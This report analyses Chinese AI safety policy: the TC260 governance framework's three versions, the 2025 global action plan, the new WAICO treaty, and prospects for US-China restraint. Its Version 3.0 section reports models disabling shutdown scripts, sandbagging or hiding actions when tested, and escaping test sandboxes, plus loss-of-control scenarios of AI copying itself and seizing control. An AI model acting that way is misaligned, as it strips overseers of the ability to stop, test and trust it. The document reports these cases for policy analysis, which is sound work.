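# Chinese government signals on AI safety and the prospect of mutual restraint with the United States

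## What is mutual restraint on AI, and why does it depend on China?

Mutual restraint on artificial intelligence would mean that the United States and China both limit or slow the development of dangerous AI, each on condition that the other does. The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are nearly all American or Chinese, so a limit in one country alone would leave companies in the other free to carry on. By early December 2026 neither government had promised to slow development, but the two had agreed to hold official talks about AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they had also agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions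 that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The people who most want such a promise fear losing control of advanced AI. Developers train these systems on data instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and nobody can reliably predict what a trained model will aim for in a new situation. A system with unintended aims and enough skill at planning or hacking might act against human intentions in ways that people could no longer correct or stop. The fear is greatest for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, because people would have the least chance of noticing and undoing a mistake. (Since September 2026 the word has also had a looser use: the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Experts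 disagree strongly about how likely such a loss of control is. Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the argument about rogue machines has led many people to dismiss the danger too quickly, since superintelligence would also give raw power to whoever had it and make dangerous technologies easier to create.

### The objection that China will not stop

A common objection to proposals to slow AI down is that if the United States stops, China will not. The online essay *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* sets out the reasoning behind this objection. On this view, if Americans want the future to accord with their values, they must build sufficiently powerful AI before their rivals do, and China is the biggest rival. The essay also identifies unstated premises in the argument, including that AI could give a superpower a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term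 for a technological lead large enough to dominate the world.

Much depends on whether AI confers decisive power. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a blog post, compares AI with electricity. Thomas Edison perhaps "won" electricity, but the balance of power between countries stayed much the same, and every developed country now has electric light. If AI is like that, a country that comes second loses some money and pride. If AI does confer decisive power, coming second could be a disaster, but it also matters whether the winner could control what it had built. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, raised that doubt on the podcast Clearer Thinking, but granted that anyone who did keep control of a superintelligence would be enormously powerful. The objection is therefore strongest when the fear of losing control is also strongest.

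Most advocates of an AI pause say they have never asked the United States to stop alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined debate between a supporter and an opponent, collects their statements. PauseAI, the biggest activist group in the area, primarily asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent, wants major powers to declare that they are willing to pause, in large enough numbers that agreeing puts no country at a disadvantage. David Krueger, who gave the keynote at a recent round of protests, describes company leaders accepting a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and then other countries.

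This addresses the objection to stopping alone, but it doesn't show that China would join. Beijing might refuse, depending on what it wants. It might also sign and then cheat, which is largely a problem of verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement.

Researchers who fear an AI catastrophe can agree on how dangerous AI is but disagree on what is worth doing, because they expect different things from China. One who expects Beijing to answer American restraint with its own has reason to press Washington to negotiate and to work on the mechanisms a treaty would need. One who expects China to continue regardless may decide that the least bad option is to help the more careful American developers stay ahead, and may also favour export controls, the US rules that limit the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to China.

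Some evidence supports the hopeful view. Krueger's stated reason for concentrating on America is that "China has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating", and US policy turned toward winning an AI race from January 2025. But a country can regulate AI for its own reasons without being willing to trade restraint for restraint. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, expects the most important steps to be domestic, at least for now. He allows for some light coordination in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* but doubts that it will take the form "We do X because you've promised to do it too". Bequelin (2026) argues in *Shooting the Suns* that the race metaphor also obscures how differently China's state and society approach AI, after four decades in which science was the country's chief engine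 of development.

A government's statements about its own intentions are hard to rely on as evidence, because a government that meant to race would also have reason to sound cooperative. Cheap talk is a statement that a government could make whatever it intended. A costly signal is an act that would hurt a government unwilling to hold back, so such a government is less likely to do it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science article, treats this credibility problem as central to many strategic questions, including war. For AI, the Georgetown University research centre CSET counts algorithm registration requirements and heavy spending on test facilities among the costly signals a state could send. China already requires developers to register their models, though mainly to control the models' output.

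### Who speaks for China

Statements that foreign reports attribute to "China" come from bodies with very different levels of influence. Sheehan's map of the bureaucracy is the most useful guide to these bodies, though Sheehan warns that parts of it are informed speculation. Its main point is that real political power lies with the Communist Party, which directs state bodies through reporting lines or through Party committees inside them.

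The top level consists of Xi, the Politburo and its smaller Standing Committee, and the Party commissions that oversee each field of policy. Officials below treat a speech by Xi as direction, although it is not a law. The Party's most authoritative journal is *Qiushi*, its journal of theory. A text by Xi in *Qiushi* is a direct statement from the leadership. An essay there by a scholar or an official is weaker evidence. It shows what the Party is willing to have published, and perhaps which way opinion is moving, but it does not commit anyone to a policy.

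The State Council is China's cabinet, led by Premier Li Qiang. It issued the national AI development plan of 2017 and the "AI+" initiative of 2025, which aims to spread AI through the economy. Its plans carry great authority within the government and have mostly promoted AI. It gives political approval to regulation but usually leaves the details to the bodies beneath it.

Among those, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) matters most for binding rules. It has led the writing and enforcement of regulations on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. It is both a Party office and a state regulator, an arrangement that DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* traces through the body's two official names. The Leiden scholar Rogier Creemers told Kuo (2023), in *In a League of Its Own*, that the CAC houses the secretariat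 of a top-level commission on cyberspace, then chaired by Xi. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has since become chair. The CAC therefore has close access to China's top leadership. It is also inward-looking and has long been preoccupied with ideology. As far as Sheehan knows, it has little experience discussing technical rules with foreign officials.

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the AI Safety Governance Framework, perhaps the Chinese document that foreign researchers cite most often. The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, take it seriously because China tends to turn such guidance into technical standards and regulation faster than the United States does. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle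 Emerging AI Risks* is more skeptical, arguing that the CAC has grown cautious about new hard law and uses TC260's updates to maintain its influence. Both readings can be true. A TC260 text is a fair guide to what Chinese experts and regulators are thinking about, but it doesn't reliably show what developers must do until a standard or rule follows.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, has a less visible role. After ChatGPT showed how far China trailed, the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across ministries. Nobody announced this, and Sheehan cannot confirm how the coordination works, but since mid-2023 the NDRC has been the second signatory on key regulations. It also runs the AI+ plan and is responsible for spreading AI, so a call for restraint from the NDRC would be more surprising, and therefore more informative,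 than the same call from a diplomat.

The Foreign Ministry leads China's AI diplomacy, and its Department of Arms Control coordinates this work internally. The ministry can state China's position abroad and negotiate, and it led the Chinese delegation at the 2024 talks with the United States. It does not regulate Chinese AI companies, so its proposals are little evidence of conduct at home unless another body acts on them. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. Its warnings matter because it is a powerful security agency, but outsiders can see little of what it does about them.

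State-linked laboratories and institutes have the least formal authority but do much of the technical work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, both belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's first attempt at an equivalent of the British and American AI safety institutes. The association is not formally part of the government. Sheehan heard that it sits under the NDRC, but is unsure whether it has any power beyond that of its members. Its scientists can advise officials and test models, but they cannot commit the state. Sheehan sees the same problem across the whole system, where people with power often lack the experience or the wish to talk to Americans, and the people best placed to do so often have no power.

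### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* explains that English speakers use "AI safety" for making systems behave as intended without causing accidental harm, and "AI security" for protecting them from attack or misuse. A Chinese official can use *anquan* without specifying which is meant, but an English translator has to choose. The official English text of the first framework, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, uses "safety" in its title but lists "equal emphasis on development and security" among its principles.

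A national standard for chatbots and similar services shows how this can mislead. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) has "basic security requirements" in its own English title. CSET's translation uses "basic safety requirements" instead, because CSET judged that most of the text concerns accidents and unforeseen problems. None of the 31 risks listed in the standard's appendix is a system escaping human control, though a foreign reader who sees CSET's title might well expect tests for dangerous capabilities. The list starts with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. Separatism follows, then various kinds of discrimination, commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, harms such as defamation, and finally inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services. Developers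 must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled output must be free of them.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cites this standard to dispute the claim by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Ten of the 17 Chinese companies that signed a public pledge on AI safety in December 2024 had also contributed to the standard, and the article infers that they probably understood the pledge in the same political sense. The overlap does not justify that inference, because a company can help write a censorship standard and still worry about accidents. Sheehan sees the CAC and the bodies under it widening their attention over roughly two years, beyond politically sensitive content to cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents, and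 in TC260's case to loss of control. Guo and Zhang (2026) give the more general and more plausible warning that governments may use the same terms, such as safety and risk, while regulating different things. Readers of any Chinese text about *anquan* therefore need to check which dangers it lists and whether anyone has to test for them.

### Timeline

- October 2023: China announces its Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles for all governments.
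- November 2023: A Chinese vice-minister of science attends the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold their first official dialogue on AI, in Geneva.
- 9 September 2024: TC260 publishes the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework.
- February 2025: Chinese institutions launch the China AI Safety and Development Association around the Paris AI summit, as the newsletter AI Safety in China records.
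- 26 July 2025: China announces its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai; the same month it proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).
- 15 September 2025: TC260 publishes version 2.0 of the framework.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, and the two sides announce an official dialogue on AI.
- July 2026: WAICO comes into being as an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai.
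- 26 September 2026: After a summit in Washington, the two governments announce the channel for AI incidents.
- 19 November 2026: In Shenzhen, Xi calls for cooperation on safety and Trump rejects global AI rules, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).
- 14–15 December 2026: The G20 summit is due in Miami; Trump says Xi will attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026).

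## What does China's AI Safety Governance Framework say about losing control of AI?

The AI Safety Governance Framework has listed loss of control among the dangers of AI since its first version, in September 2024. The second version, in September 2025, and the third, in September 2026, each treated the danger as closer than the version before. The first described machines seizing control as something that might happen one day, while the third described models that had refused to shut down. All three versions are guidance, so a developer who ignores them does not in itself break the law.

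### Authors and structure

TC260 has released every version during China's annual cybersecurity week, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) guided the drafting. CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, organised the work on version 2.0. Like TC260, it sits under the CAC. According to Sheehan and Singer, that version's acknowledgements include the most influential technical bodies close to the government, along with leading laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The official notice for version 3.0, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), credits the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology centre, and unnamed research institutes and companies.

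Geopolitechs describes the drafting of the first version as a search for consensus, meant to produce a practical document that industry would accept. The text is therefore decent evidence of what Chinese specialists agree on. It is also unlikely to demand anything expensive of developers, since they helped write it.

Each version opens with principles, sorts risks into classes, pairs them with technical countermeasures, adds measures for governments and industry, and gives safety guidance. Version 1.0 organised the guidance by role, with separate lists for model developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. Version 2.0 reorganised it by stage in a system's life, from research through deployment and operation to everyday use. The framework's first commitment is to development. "Prioritize the innovative development of AI" appears near the top of version 1.0, and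 version 3.0 calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务).

### One risk, from description to action

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) describes loss of control in a single sentence: AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". Researchers outside China who worry about loss of control describe a similar scenario, apart from self-awareness, which a system would not need in order to be dangerous. The framework lists this risk last in a group of "ethical risks", after discrimination and changing views on employment, fertility and education.

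A table at the end of the document lists countermeasures for each risk. The only technical countermeasure for AI becoming uncontrollable is that AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, should have "high-efficient emergency management and control measures". The table also lists five governance measures, including graded management of AI applications, better training for safety specialists and more international exchange. It lists the same five for every risk in the use of AI, including misleading content and help with drug crime, so none is specific to loss of control.

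The framework mostly expects users to act. Its guidance tells organisations in key sectors to ensure that AI products "remain subject to human control" and that they can switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. Service providers should report safety incidents to the authorities. Developers should test their models regularly, write up the results and keep commercial versions that can revert to earlier ones. The guidance comes closest to instructing developers about loss of control when it says they should develop "effective and reliable alignment algorithms", meaning ways of making a model's behaviour match human values, but this appears in a passage mainly about bias.

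The framework's remedy therefore doesn't match the risk it describes. Emergency controls at a power company would help if the company's own AI system failed, but they would do little about a model that copied itself out of the laboratory training it. The framework doesn't make anyone in particular responsible for that case.

### What version 2.0 changed

The preface to version 2.0 explains that AI had advanced "beyond expectation" in a year, referring to two developments: models that reason through problems at length, and small, efficient open models that almost anyone can run. Jiang (2025), in the China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes the new text at length. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, written for a European project that follows Chinese standards, compares the structure of the two versions. The comparison below draws on these sources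 and on Sheehan and Singer's analysis.

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | One of several "ethical risks"; emergency controls in key sectors | A principle of its own; humans keep the final decision; "circuit breakers" for extreme situations |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | AI could help non-experts to make and use them | Adds how models come to hold the knowledge, and how terrorists might get it out |
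| Open weights | Flaws in a base model can pass to models built on it | Adds that criminals could more easily train "malicious models" |
| Labour | Changing views on employment | A marked fall in demand for traditional labour |
| Grading of risks | A call to grade AI systems, without levels | Five levels, from low to extremely serious |

The new version kept the old list of loss-of-control behaviours and added a possible cause, sudden "leaps" in intelligence. Jiang quotes it as saying that such leaps "cannot be excluded" and could create risks of AI "vying with humanity for control". The passage belongs to a new class of "derivative" risks, meaning effects on society as a whole, which also includes job losses and the use of electricity, land and water.

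The more important addition was a fifth governing principle, on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. A new appendix on trustworthy AI lists human control first. It says a "human control system should be established at critical stages of AI systems", but not who should establish it. The proposed countermeasure is more concrete than in version 1.0, since "circuit breakers and one-click control" would at least let an operator cut a system off. Version 3.0 returned to the harder question of whether a cut-off would work on a system capable of resisting it.

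The Chinese term for "loss of control", *shikong* (失控), can describe a skidding car or a rogue superintelligence, and these texts use it for several different dangers. An earlier passage in Version 1.0 discusses "loss of control caused by improper use or external attacks" in systems such as self-driving cars. Version 2.0 warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to weapons, meaning that people might fail to contain dangerous information. Version 3.0 uses *shikong* for a single robot that malfunctions within a group, and for misbehaving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. For the largest danger, it also uses a more exact phrase, *tuoli renlei kongzhi* (脱离人类控制), "escaping human control". Counting mentions of "loss of control" to measure Chinese concern would therefore combine different fears.

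Version 2.0 explains more clearly how AI could spread knowledge of weapons. Developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include the basics of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some systems can also look up outside documents while answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Sheehan and Singer think this is perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern training takes in knowledge with military uses. Version 1.0 had already called for keeping sensitive weapons data out of training, one of the remedies they quote, and for preventing weapons-making by tracing how customers use AI systems.

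Open-weight models are the area where Chinese policy conflicts most with fears of catastrophe. Once a developer has released a model's parameters, it cannot recall them, and anyone with a copy can try to train the safeguards away. Version 1.0 recommended making AI technology available on open-source terms, partly to protect China's supply chain. Version 2.0 contains what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. They find its answer unsatisfying, understandably, since it proposes only to better assess how flaws spread from one model to another and does not suggest that some models might be too dangerous to release.

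### Version 3.0 and models that resist shutdown

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is noticeably more worried in tone. It says that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress through "recursive self-improvement" (自我递归提升), in which AI systems help to make better AI systems. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of that process will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. Version 1.0 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The matching passage in version 3.0 includes risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展).

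The biggest change is that the framework now lists behaviour that departs from expectations among the basic technical faults of models, close to hallucination. It still lists escape from human control among the derivative risks to society. According to the new entry, a model pursuing a task may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions.

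A box in the text describes cases that it attributes to industry reports. Some models that were told to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Models trying to raise their test scores also broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems. The text concludes that such behaviour poses new challenges for people's ability to control and interrupt AI, and for the usefulness of safety tests. A model that can disable a shutdown script might also disable version 2.0's circuit breakers.

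The box names neither the models nor the companies, and it reports no original tests. But the Framework accepts these reports as a description of the present. The government would have had no reason to include such cases in its main technical guidance if it wanted to dismiss loss of control as science fiction.

Much of the rest of the document is about agents. An appendix on managing their risks runs to about nine pages, compared with about two for the principles of trustworthy AI. A new passage covers agents that, while pursuing a legitimate goal, form the intention to attack a computer system and carry out the attack themselves. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that since late 2025 models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. He sees a "structural shift" in governance because agents' online actions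 now affect the physical world, according to an account of the interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

Version 3.0 is more direct than earlier versions about the risks of open models. It warns that others can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. The same paragraph criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit rules that the developer sets alone. Criticising both kinds of model suits Chinese companies, which have released many of the leading open-weight models.

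Versions 1.0 and 3.0 of the Framework also both list as a risk inherent in AI that certain countries will use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. The Framework therefore treats US export controls as an AI safety risk. In its terms, if the US tightened chip controls to slow dangerous AI, it would be adding to one risk to try to reduce another.

### How guidance becomes a standard

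The usual first step in turning a framework into rules is a plan for technical standards, which are detailed requirements for meeting a general aim. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 came out, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. By October 2025, some of the standards on labelling AI-made content were final and in force. Work on a standard for grading risks began sooner. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 invited organisations to help draft one ten days after releasing version 2.0.

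China's rules for chatbots have gone from technical document to national standard. TC260 published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* as a technical document in February 2024, before the Framework existed. Fourteen months later, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard on the same subject, which took effect in November 2025. The standard does not cover escape from human control. CSET, which translated both documents, thinks it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how fast they update their models.

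TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide from January 2026, continues in this practical direction by addressing safety in the use of AI. Its drafters include CNCERT/CC, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei, as well as two large state banks and data centres belonging to the health and education authorities. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told state television that industry groups could also bring AI users and security companies together to write their own standards, some of which might later become national standards.

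Topics in the framework can become standards, sometimes quickly. Labelling and content, which the CAC already cared about and knew how to check, are furthest along. Loss of control is further from becoming a standard, partly because there is no agreed test for it.

### What the Framework obliges anyone to do

Another country could rely on a limit on dangerous AI only if the limit had a defined point at which it applied, an action the developer must then take, and some consequence for refusing. The closest Version 1.0 comes to defining such a point is its proposal to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached "a certain threshold", but it gives no figure.

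Version 2.0 grades risks by how people use a system, how intelligent the system is and how widely it has spread. The "level of intelligence" factor could in principle become a capability threshold. But Sheehan and Singer find the scheme high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and the drafters ask each sector's regulators to adapt it to their own field. SESEC describes the five levels as a way of choosing more targeted safety measures, and mentions none at which work must stop. Version 3.0 keeps the three factors and still calls for matching the response to the grade.

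Version 1.0 of the framework advises service providers to reserve the right to end a service early if customers misuse it, and version 2.0 adds circuit breakers. These measures interrupt a system that is already running. Neither they nor a rollback would halt the training of more capable models, which is the kind of pause that worried researchers want.

Version 1.0 contains no penalties, and a guidance document could not impose them, but it can still put some pressure on companies. In the Chinese text of Wen's interview, 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen calls version 3.0 a *biaochi* (标尺), a measuring rod that regulators can use to judge a company even though the document is not compulsory law. Wen adds that companies that follow it may win more trust from users. An informal standard used by officials can matter more to developers who must register their models than its legal status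 suggests, though an outsider would find it very hard to tell whether an official had used it.

Officials also admit that they cannot yet check some of what the document asks for. According to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the national radio's website, the government is meant to set rules and standards and monitor results, while companies carry the main responsibility and build safety into every step from design to retirement. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes three layers of assessment, in which companies test themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators do spot checks. But in the same report Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, says that China urgently needs regular professional testing of whether safety guardrails work. If that testing is still missing, third parties and regulators cannot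 yet detect many of the problems that companies miss.

### Competing readings

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called version 2.0 a "major leap" in the logic of governance. According to Jiang, Wang argued that the aim had moved from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, and that the new version extended the scope of safety to humanity's long-term survival. The CAC published Wang's commentary on its own website, so it is closer to an official explanation than an independent review. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, similarly wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

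Both descriptions exaggerate how new this was. A year earlier, version 1.0 had already mentioned AI seizing control and AI helping to make weapons of mass destruction, and had said that users in key sectors should keep AI under human control. Version 2.0 ranked these dangers higher and explained them better. That is a real change in emphasis, but it created no new powers for officials or duties for developers.

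Geopolitechs treats the series as the CAC's substitute for new binding law. It calls version 1.0 a "declaration", a general toolbox of principles, and version 2.0 an "instruction manual" with more than thirty measures for different stages of a system's life. Sheehan and Singer expect more to follow from the series. They think the Chinese authorities are betting that standards and model testing, which they can revise quickly, will let them manage AI without burdensome new regulation.

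These two accounts fit different parts of the document. Labelling went from guidance to working standards within about a year, as Sheehan and Singer would predict. On loss of control, the Geopolitechs account fits better so far. After three versions, the framework has a principle, a list of incidents and some suggested switches, but no threshold that would require a developer to stop. A mandatory test for models that resist shutdown would be good evidence that this was changing.

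There is also reason to think the concern is sincere. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI system beyond human control would be beyond the Party's control too, so the Party has little need for foreign researchers to persuade it that losing control is bad. But they judge that Beijing gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks "in both rhetoric and practice", and that its binding rules will still focus mainly on controlling political content.

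They also think the Framework is meant mainly for a domestic audience, despite its official English translation and its stated purpose of carrying out China's Global AI Governance Initiative. TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a United Nations meeting at which China presented a different AI initiative. They do not think version 2.0 laid the groundwork for any particular international agreement. If they are right, the text is better evidence of what Chinese officials believe than a diplomatic speech would be, but weak evidence of what China would agree to.

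Version 3.0 goes a little further in that direction. Its opening principles include "actively studying" shared norms for handling catastrophic risks (灾难性风险), and they name the new World AI Cooperation Organization as a place for countries to coordinate their rules and standards. Studying norms does not commit China to restraint, and the framework does not say what the norms should require.

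## What do China's global action plan and its new AI organisation commit anyone to?

Neither the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 nor the treaty signed a year later to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) obliges China to limit the AI its companies build. The plan is a list of recommendations to the whole world. The treaty binds the states that ratify it, but it mainly requires them to run and fund an organisation that helps poorer countries obtain AI. Both follow from a shorter Chinese text of 2023, which was in some ways firmer about the dangers than the plan.

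### The Initiative of October 2023

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Within a week, China's UN ambassador sent it to the Secretary-General with a covering *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, introduces its proposals with the words "we would like to suggest the following", and they are not legally binding.

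Some of the suggestions are close to what researchers worried about AI want. They call for developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and for a testing system based on levels of risk. They also call for countries to work together to stop terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI, and for major countries in particular to be prudent about its military uses.

Other passages would make restraint harder. China wants all countries to have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, evidently a reference to US export controls. An agreement that limited only the United States and China would be consistent with these principles. But for the limit to last, the two would probably also have to stop other countries from building what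 they had given up, which would be much harder to reconcile with equal rights for all.

### Thirteen points, one of them on safety

Premier Li Qiang announced China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. Scientists also hold dialogues on safety around the conference. The White House had released its own AI Action Plan a few days earlier (ANSI, *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance*, 2025). The Chinese plan's 13 points fall into four rough groups.

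| Group | Points |
|---|---|
| Development and access | 1: seizing AI's opportunities; 2: innovation; 3: use across industries; 5: open-source ecosystems; 9: use by the public sector; 12: helping developing countries to build capacity |
| Infrastructure and data | 4: clean power, networks, computing power and data centres; 6: high-quality data; 7: energy use and the environment |
| Standards and institutions | 8: shared standards and norms; 11: the UN's Global Digital Compact; 13: dialogue among companies, researchers and governments |
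| Safety | 10: governance of AI safety |

None of the 13 points mentions a severe risk, such as loss of control or help with making weapons of mass destruction. The introduction refers to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and includes controllability among the aims, but the plan omits the 2023 sentence about human control and the passages on terrorists and military AI. TC260 had included AI seizing control in its domestic framework ten months earlier, so Chinese officials were aware of these dangers. A likely explanation is that the plan was for a foreign audience, much of it in developing countries that were more worried about missing out on AI than about losing control of it.

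Under point 10 of the plan, governments should "conduct timely risk assessment of AI" and "build a risk testing and evaluation system for AI". They should also manage AI by category and tier, share information about threats, prepare emergency responses, spend more on making AI safe and interpretable, set up open platforms for sharing good practice, and "promote international cooperation on AI safety governance worldwide". These are sensible aims, and several also appear in TC260's framework. But the plan does not specify who would test which models or what a developer would have to do if a model failed.

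Point 12 of the plan, which might matter more for mutual restraint, encourages leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which one country could accept another's test results. The United States and China would need something similar to rely on each other's testing. But the plan presents these platforms as one of several ways to help developing countries, alongside joint laboratories and training courses, and does not tie them to limits on dangerous models.

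Much of the plan would speed up AI. Point 2 encourages "bold experimentation and exploration" and the removal of technology barriers, while point 4 calls for faster construction of data centres and computing power. A government that followed all 13 points would have more AI in its factories, hospitals and ministries, and perhaps better testing. *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (Wang and Gong, 2025) reports that Li urged countries to agree soon on a framework and rules with broad consensus, but the plan contains no draft of such rules.

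### A more worried tone in 2026

A year later, the Chinese hosts of the same conference said more about the dangers of AI. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) called for AI to be "always under human control" and for countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Four of the 15 points in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) deal mainly with security, covering human control, threats to critical infrastructure, the behaviour of AI agents, and misuse by terrorists and criminals.

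The Chair's Statement also has the sentence that comes closest to asking for restraint: "Global leading AI enterprises should advance R&D with prudence". It adds that companies should equip large language models with the necessary guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. The 2025 plan had no equivalent passage about frontier models, so this is a change in what China was willing to put in an international text. But the passage has little practical force, because a chair's statement is the host's account of a meeting, which the governments attending do not sign, and almost any company could describe its own research as prudent.

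Xi also repeated China's complaint about technology controls in his speech, saying that countries should "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". The numerical promises were all offers of help. Over five years China would provide 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars for developing countries, open AI application centres with six regional groups, and enable 30 countries to use a Chinese weather-warning system. Outsiders will be able to check whether China delivers these, but the passages on human control contain nothing that can be checked in a comparable way.

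On the same day, the NDRC, China's planning agency, and other departments issued a plan for international cooperation on AI. The plan covers eight areas. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists five of them: data, computing power, open source, applications and talent. All five would help AI to spread, which is the NDRC's job.

### From Li's proposal to a signed treaty

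Li had proposed the new organisation in the same 2025 speech (Cao, 2025, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*). Xi took up the proposal on 1 November 2025 at a summit of the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC in Gyeongju, South Korea. By June 2026 China was stepping up its preparations and inviting everyone to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

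No country had formally announced that it would join the new organisation before the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). In May, *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) had observed that developing countries used Chinese AI products and attended seminars but had not backed Beijing's new institutions. Two months later 29 countries, including China, signed the agreement, and eight more soon followed. These countries have now backed one of those institutions, but their membership doesn't show that they share China's views on how to govern AI.

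Xi told the conference on 17 July that WAICO had "come into being". Legally, the agreement takes effect only once three states have ratified it, not when they sign it. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, sees a risk in this low threshold. WAICO could start work quickly with three members, but it would hardly be a world organisation if the other signatories were slow to ratify.

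### What the agreement requires

Safety is part of one of WAICO's four purposes. According to Magliveras, Article 2 of the agreement commits the organisation to making human-centred AI available to all, expanding cooperation in a fair environment, narrowing the gap in access between countries, and addressing the risks of AI collectively while promoting AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy.

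Article 3 lists the organisation's functions, and none is specifically about safety. WAICO is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, build members' capacity, encourage joint research and open-source development, support global governance of AI in step with the UN, and work with other international bodies. It is also to align members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, which could include safety standards if the members wanted. None of these functions involves inspecting laboratories or checking compliance with rules. Article 3 also limits WAICO to civilian AI, so it could not deal with the military systems that a rival government might fear most.

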